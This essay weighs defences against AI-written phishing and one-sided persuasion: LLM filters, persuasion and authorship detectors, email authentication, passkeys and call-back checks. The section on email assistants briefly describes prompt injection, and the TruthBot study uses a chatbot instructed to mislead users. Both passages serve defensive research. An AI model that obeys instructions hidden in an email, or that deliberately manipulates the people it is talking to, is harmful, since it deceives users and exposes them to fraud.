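If neither training nor labels help much, readers might decide to distrust any message that seems persuasive. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a Cambridge paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, explains why such distrust could become reasonable and why that would be a loss. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and considers it plausible that such AI won't be reliably truthful. If so, the spread of persuasive AI-written arguments would undermine our warrant (roughly, our entitlement) to hold beliefs we form through argument.

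Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. The usual example is a wall that looks red. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses their reason to think the wall is red, but doesn't gain a reason to think it is any other colour.

The same thing could happen to arguments, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader is convinced by 60% of arguments for true conclusions and 20% of arguments for false ones. Being convinced then triples the odds that a conclusion is true. If AI made 90% of the arguments on each side convincing, being convinced would leave the odds unchanged. It would no longer give the reader a reason to believe a conclusion, whether true or false.

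On some questions, being persuaded may already give undecided people almost no evidence that a claim is true. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded unsure people of wrong answers almost as often as right ones. For people who had started out confident, being persuaded was still some evidence that the answer was right.

The Cambridge argument depends on the prediction that AI will become much more persuasive than people. Evidence from short messages gives that prediction little support so far, since the AI lost its lead over practised debaters when it had to write as briefly as they did. *Sophistry on steroids?*, another philosophy paper, starts from research that finds AI roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts and concludes that some of the worries may be overblown. It puts more weight on the risk that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the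 arguments people use to discuss public issues. That could happen even if no single AI-written message were especially persuasive.

Even if the argument is right, it supports a narrower response than distrusting everything. A resident who has lost confidence in the bus lane email should return to whatever view they held before reading it. It would be a mistake to decide that the lane must be good because the case against it was so convincing. The resident can also keep believing any facts they have confirmed, such as the closure of four shops, but should doubt the inference that the lane harmed trade.

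### The cost of rejecting true messages

People who avoid persuasive messages also miss the ones that would correct their mistakes. Jones and Bergen consider whether people will stop engaging with new arguments and become locked into their existing beliefs, although they also think true arguments may win out. The Cambridge author adds that persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. General suspicion would make this easier, because a shopkeeper who dislikes the bus lane could dismiss the council's figures as clever AI writing while accepting the campaigner's email without question.

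The harm from general suspicion is easier to count for fraudulent requests. In the imaginary office where attackers can easily gather true details, 590 requests name a real coworker and project, and 50 of them are fraudulent. Refusing them all would stop 50 frauds and turn away 540 genuine requests, or about 11 for every fraud. Suppose a warning made staff refuse a random quarter of these requests, without making them any better at telling fraudulent requests from genuine ones. They would stop 12 or 13 frauds and turn away 135 genuine requests, which is the same ratio.

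Ho, Hydari and Pistachio all measured how people responded to simulated phishing. We can't tell from their figures whether trained staff also ignored more genuine email, so any fall in clicks could be partly because staff opened fewer links of any kind. Researchers could find out by including ordinary requests from real colleagues in the same trial and counting how many went unanswered.

Staff can contact the supposed sender to check a request, rather than simply trusting or refusing it. At three minutes each, checking all 590 requests would take about 30 hours. That is a lot of time, but the checks could stop most of the frauds without staff having to refuse hundreds of genuine requests.

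## Software that screens messages and checks on the sender

Staff have time to check only a few of the emails they receive, but software can check every one. Some programs scan the text for signs of fraud or slant. Others check only where a message came from, or which website a login request comes from. Accurate, well-written emails are a much bigger problem for the programs that scan the text.

### A language model as a phishing filter

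Heiding and colleagues, who sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, also tested whether language models could recognise such emails. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails, 18 of which were genuine and came from the researchers' own inboxes. They asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each email was to be suspicious, and counted a score of 50 or more as a detection.

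| Emails | Number | Share Claude flagged | Share GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent to the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented recipients | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing and spam | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Genuine | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails, or 97.25%, and raised no false alarms. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing or spam, so it did better on the carefully researched emails than on the crude ones. GPT-4o did better on the crude emails and missed most of the AI-written ones. Both models date from 2024, and the gap between their results is a reason not to generalise from either.

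Claude's success also doesn't show that it recognized the phishing emails by their wording. When it explained its suspicions, it often mentioned the sender's address and other sender details, much as the volunteers had. The team's own tool had written 301 of the 363 phishing emails from one set of instructions, so those 301 probably had more in common than emails from 301 different attackers would.

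In a smaller test of five models on 20 emails, the models recognised more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what it was for. This resembles Levine's claim that people rarely consider deception until something prompts them to. But when asked whether emails were suspicious, one of the models, from the French company Mistral, also flagged many of the genuine ones.

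### Why 18 genuine emails are too few

A filter that wrongly flags one genuine email in ten would still have a 15% chance of correctly passing 18 genuine emails in a row, so the test can't distinguish an excellent filter from one that raises too many false alarms for daily use.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails and 1% of them are phishing, the share that Heiding's team cites for email in general. A filter that detects 97% of phishing would flag 97 of the 100 phishing emails. The number of genuine emails it would also flag depends on its false-alarm rate.

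| False-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 18 emails | Genuine emails flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flagged emails that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 83% | 99 | 49% |
| 5% | 40% | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 15% | 990 | 9% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean that about half the flagged emails were genuine. The researchers would have needed to test about 3,000 genuine emails without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a test set of phishing websites, shows the same problem in practice, as all the detectors did worse when the share of phishing sites fell towards realistic levels.

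Studies with larger numbers of genuine emails have found many false alarms. In *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026) tested four open models on 250 genuine emails from real mailboxes, and the models flagged 12% to 40% of them. The researchers then showed each model similar emails from the user's past mail, along with reports on the reputation of any domains and links. False alarms fell to between 4% and 32%, and every model still caught at least 98% of the phishing.

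A filter with access to past mail might detect that Tom has never sent Dana a link to drawings. But the phishing emails in this test came from public collections and security feeds, so the test provides little evidence about emails written for one recipient after research. Even the best result, a 4% false alarm rate, would mean 396 false alarms in the imaginary office.

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer systems on 1,500 email records. The most accurate caught 98% of the phishing but also flagged about 290 of the 760 genuine emails. These results are a poor guide to how well a filter would do with whole emails, because the records included details such as the subject line and the number of spelling errors but not the message itself.

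According to *PiMRef* (2025), two widely used older filters, Rspamd and SpamAssassin, rarely raise false alarms but miss most phishing.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a leading model cost about $3 to $9 at 2025 prices, and conclude that this may already be worthwhile for some organisations. They don't count the cost of false alarms. In the imaginary office, screening all 10,000 emails would cost $34 to $89. If staff spent three minutes on each of the 99 false alarms in the table's second row, they would lose about five hours, worth about $170 at the average US wage.

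### Detecting persuasion

The bus lane email isn't phishing, so a phishing filter shouldn't flag it. Software could look for persuasion instead. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 texts, to test how well this works.

The English part used 500 persuasive passages from each of three sources: news articles, posts by diplomats and government officials on X, and debates on a Reddit forum. Four language models produced new versions of each passage. The comparison passages came from the same sources, and human annotators had classed them as not persuasive. Four models then classified the passages as persuasive or not.

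The researchers scored the detectors from 0 to 1 on F1, which combines the share of persuasive passages a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. The detectors scored almost the same on paraphrased passages as on the human originals. They scored about 5% higher when the writing model had intensified the persuasion, and 10% higher when it had written freely from a short summary. But they scored 20% lower on average when the model had made the persuasion subtler while keeping the content. In the worst case, a detector's score on news passages fell from 0.74 to 0.40. The pattern was the same in five other languages.

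The four detectors were not very good to begin with. They scored between 0.62 and 0.67 on the human-written Reddit passages, and a program that called every passage persuasive would score 0.67, because half of them were. The study didn't measure whether the subtler passages still changed anyone's mind. If they didn't, a writer who hid the persuasion would lose much of the benefit.

Even a perfect detector of persuasion would be of little use to the residents of Mill Road. They can already see that the campaigner wants them to oppose the lane, and an honest reply from the council would be persuasive too. They need to know whether the email leaves out important facts.

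### Detecting AI authorship

Software can also try to determine whether AI wrote a message, for example by looking at its style. Modzelewski and colleagues found that AI-written persuasive texts generally had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and fewer function words such as "the" and "of".

Another method is a watermark, which a developer builds into the model. The model slightly favours some words over others according to a secret pattern, and software that has the pattern can check whether those words appear more often than chance would explain. Wall (2025), in *Machine Learning and Watermarking for Accurate Detection of AI-Generated Phishing Emails*, proposes watermarks as an additional way to trace AI-written phishing. This works only if the developer has added a watermark, and many criminals can choose a model without one.

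*SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes recognising that AI wrote a message from recognising that the message is deceptive. Even a perfect authorship detector would do only the first, since an honest sender may use AI and a thief may write by hand. Labels on AI-edited emails have the same limitation.

Chen and colleagues also tested ten detectors that look for phishing rather than authorship. Their performance depended heavily on which model wrote the emails. One detector scored 0.64 on phishing from one model and 0.19 on phishing from another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A filter that works well against the models criminals use today could therefore become much less useful when they switch models.

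Deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice, present a similar problem. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that a perfect deepfake detector could still fail to prevent fraud if its warning came too late or the victim ignored it. They would judge a defence by the share of attacks it stops and the share of honest interactions it leaves alone. These would be good measures for email filters too.

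### Supplying what an email leaves out

Because every claim in the bus lane email is true, fact-checking software would have to search for relevant facts that the email doesn't mention. Chandler's *TruthBot* describes a program that does something like this for conversations with chatbots. While a user talks to one chatbot, a second answers the same questions. The second is instructed to give the strongest evidence on every side and mention anything important that might be overlooked.

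Chandler tested TruthBot in 18,000 conversations about 15 claims, such as whether childhood vaccines are safe and whether rent control makes housing less affordable. AI models played both the chatbots and the users, and each simulated user began with a belief of 50 out of 100. A chatbot told to argue against the evidence moved these beliefs 19 to 27 points in the wrong direction. Adding TruthBot reduced the shift by 30% to 71% in five of the six combinations of models, and reversed it in the sixth. When the chatbot was honest, TruthBot usually increased its effect and otherwise reduced it only slightly.

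These results may not apply to people, because a simulated user reads both answers in full and a busy resident might not open the second. Costello and Pelrine's experiments with real participants are better evidence that a correction can work, although the chatbot that made the corrections had seen the whole first conversation.

The test also included false statements as well as misleading true ones. In Chandler's vaccine example, the misleading chatbot made false claims about why diseases had declined, which an ordinary fact-checker could have caught. TruthBot worked best where there was a clear scientific consensus. With one combination of models, it reduced the misleading effect by only 1% on economic sanctions and 6% on the health effects of 5G.

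Local disputes could be even harder for a screening program, which can mention the six new shops on Mill Road only if someone has recorded that they opened. It could easily find a newspaper story about the bakery's losses but miss the recovery, which nobody reported. Telling the program to be complete, like telling a model to be accurate, doesn't guarantee that it will be.

Chandler also used another model to compare the two chatbots' answers and detect whether the first was being manipulative. It detected at least 94% of the manipulative chatbots in every combination, but the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 8% of the honest ones in the best case and 78% in the worst. A similar warning on a campaigner's honest email would be unfair to the campaigner.

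### Assistants that can be misled

More people are letting an AI assistant summarise or answer their email. An assistant might spot a suspicious request that its user would miss, but an email can also mislead the assistant. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three leading models of the time detected phishing with more than 90% accuracy. It also warns about prompt injection, in which an email contains text that the model treats as instructions.

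The danger is greater if the assistant can act without asking. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that how well an email assistant handled phishing depended on its standing instructions. With the worst instructions, which the researchers had searched for, assistants failed more than 97% of the time. Few organisations would choose instructions that bad, so this is a worst case rather than a typical failure rate.

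An accurate email can lead an assistant to produce a misleading summary, even if the email contains no hidden instructions. A faithful summary of the bus lane email would repeat its four favourable facts and leave out the six new shops, which the email doesn't mention. A resident might also trust the summary more than the email, because the summary seems to come from a neutral source.

### What email authentication verifies

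Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, says in *Ask a security trainer* (August 2026) that the core defences against email phishing still apply despite AI. Several of them don't depend on the email's text, including email authentication, which mail servers carry out before a message reaches the inbox.

1. An email has two sender addresses. Dana sees the "From" address. The other, the return address, tells mail servers where to report a failed delivery, and most mail programs hide it. Without further checks, a sender can put almost anything in either.
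2. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the return address. The owner of a domain, which is the part of an address after the @ sign, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
3. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
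4. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the address Dana sees. Without it, a thief could pass SPF and DKIM with one domain while showing another in the "From" line. DMARC requires at least one of the two checks to succeed for the domain in the "From" address. The owner of that domain can also ask other servers to reject messages that fail or send them to spam.

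If Dana's firm uses all three with a strict policy, a thief's email with the firm's real domain in the "From" line will usually fail the checks. But the thief could register a domain that differs from the firm's by one letter and publish a server list and a key for it. The email would then pass every check, because it really did come from that domain. DMARC doesn't test whether the domain belongs to the firm, and Dana's mail program may show only the sender's name, "Tom Okafor".

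A thief who has broken into Tom's account can write from his real address instead of a lookalike domain. The email goes through the firm's own servers with a valid signature, so even a careful check of the address won't expose the fraud. Authentication also doesn't stop a sender who openly writes as a stranger, like the supposed house buyer who contacted more than 30 estate agents.

Heiding and colleagues sent their emails from domains they had bought for the trial, and no filter blocked any of the AI-written ones.

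Authentication costs little to run, but setting it up can take time because a firm has to identify every outside service that sends mail in its name, such as a payroll company. If it misses one, a strict policy may block genuine messages. Many mailing lists also add a footer, which can invalidate the signature. The bus lane email could therefore fail the checks even though a real resident sent it.

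### Passkeys

The link in the email to Dana leads to a page that collects passwords. A passkey replaces a password with something such a page can't collect. When Dana sets one up for a website, Dana's phone or computer creates a pair of keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in an encrypted backup. When Dana logs in, the website sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

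The browser uses a passkey only on the domain where Dana created it. Even if Dana believes the email and follows its link to a convincing copy of the firm's login page, the browser finds no passkey for that address, and Dana has no password to type in instead. Codes sent by text message don't provide the same protection, because Dana could type the code into the fake page and the thief could use it immediately.

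A passkey protects only the login, so Dana could still send confidential drawings to the thief, pay a false invoice or install a harmful program. If the firm also accepts a password as a backup, the thief can ask for that. The main burdens are helping staff set up passkeys, replacing lost devices and dealing with older systems that don't support them. Someone without a suitable phone or computer may need a separate security key, which usually costs a few tens of dollars.

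Most phishing emails still ask the reader to follow a link. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails that people and organisations reported between June 2025 and June 2026, and found that 73% asked the reader to visit a web page. Not all of those pages ask for a login, so passkeys would stop fewer than 73% of the attacks.

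### Confirming through a known number

Some requests need confirmation from a person. If an email asks Dana's firm to pay a supplier into a new bank account, someone in accounts can telephone the supplier and ask whether the change is genuine. The supplier's answer does not depend on how well written or accurate the email is, and a thief who controls the supplier's email account rarely controls its telephone as well.

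A phone number used to check on the sender has to come from somewhere other than the email, such as an old contract or the firm's own records. Park and colleagues found that the share of phishing emails about invoices that tell people to phone or make contact in some other way outside the web rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Someone who calls the number in one of these emails reaches the thief. Replying to the email to ask whether it is genuine also reaches the thief if the thief controls the account.

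Ho, Khushu and Raza describe an attempted fraud in which someone impersonated a Ferrari executive. The recipient stopped it by asking a question that relied on knowledge he shared with the real executive. Such a question is useful when a call can't wait, but the answer must be something an attacker can't look up. A question about the March drawings wouldn't help Dana, because the thief already knows about them. Ho, Khushu and Raza also treat a refusal to allow independent checks as a warning sign, since a real executive would not normally object to a call.

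Calling about every request would take too long, but a firm can limit calls to requests that involve new or changed bank details. If it receives ten of these a month and each call takes five minutes, the calls take ten hours a year, which costs about $350 at the average US wage. The average loss in complaints to the FBI about business email compromise was $123,000. On those figures, the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every 350 years.

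The larger difficulty may be that an employee has to feel able to delay a payment that the chief executive seems to want immediately. A firm can make this easier by requiring the call in every case, so that nobody has to decide whether a particular email looks suspicious. This also avoids relying on staff to notice that something is wrong, which is the weakness of training.

Software that reads the text could help by reminding people to call and check the request. In Heiding and colleagues' first detection test, models that were asked how to respond to suspicious emails recommended steps such as checking the request through a second channel. With a reminder like this, a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve, and the message isn't lost.

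### Limiting public information

Attackers can't use information that isn't available. Heiding and colleagues recommend that people review what they have made public, sort it by its usefulness to themselves and to an attacker, and first remove whatever helps only an attacker. They accept that a researcher may need a Google Scholar page, or a jobseeker a LinkedIn profile. They hypothesize that most people could remove something without losing much, but they did not test this.

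In the Braunschweig trial, personalisation worked on staff with short profiles but hardly at all on those with long ones. Removing a few details from a long profile might therefore achieve nothing, or even make the profile easier for the model to use, though the trial didn't test this.

Which facts are public probably matters more than how many. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, naming a coworker and a shared project gave the attacker the clearest gain. Dana's firm could stop publishing lists of who is working on what and leave colleagues' names out of automatic replies to outsiders, but clients might then find it harder to reach the right person. The county may also have to publish the deadline for the bridge survey, whatever the firm prefers.

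Dana can't do this alone, because Priya's or Tom's page may mention the same project. Old copies of a page can also remain online after someone deletes it. And a thief who has broken into a mailbox can read about the project there.

### The two emails compared

The table takes the email to Dana and the bus lane email through each of these defences.

| Defence | Email to Dana (fraudulent request) | Bus lane email (one-sided argument) |
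|---|---|---|
| AI phishing filter | May flag the link or sender, but may also flag genuine requests | Has no fraud to find |
| Persuasion detector | Finds little, since the email mostly makes a routine request | May detect persuasion, which readers can already see |
| AI authorship detector or watermark | Doesn't separate a thief from a colleague who uses AI | Doesn't show whether facts are missing |
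| Checking each claim | Confirms Priya's leave and the deadline | Confirms the closures and the ambulance's delay |
| AI reader that adds missing evidence | Could help if it knows how Tom normally sends drawings | Could mention the six new shops, if it can find a record of them |
| Email authentication | Stops most forgeries of the firm's domain, but not a lookalike domain or hijacked account | Shows at most that the message came from the campaigner's domain |
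| Passkey | Stops the fake page from stealing a usable login | Has no effect, because the email asks for no login |
| Call to a known number | Reveals that Tom did not write the email | Confirms that the campaigner wrote the email |
| Less public information | Gives the thief fewer details for the pretext | May make the missing facts harder to find |

Dana's firm has several good options, none of which requires Dana to recognize that the email is deceptive. A passkey protects the login even when nobody thinks to call Tom. Calling Tom exposes the false sender, which also helps when the thief wants drawings or money rather than the login.

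Sender checks do much less for the residents, because the campaigner wrote under their real name. The checks would help against an impostor, such as a car park company writing under a resident's name, because residents would learn that the author had a financial interest in the result. They still wouldn't learn that six shops had opened, a fact that a neighbour with no financial interest could also leave out.

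Publishing less may protect Dana but could make things worse for the residents. They would be better off if the council regularly published the number of shops opening and closing on Mill Road, along with ambulance times before and after the lane. An AI reader or a resident with ten minutes to spare before Thursday's vote could then find those figures.
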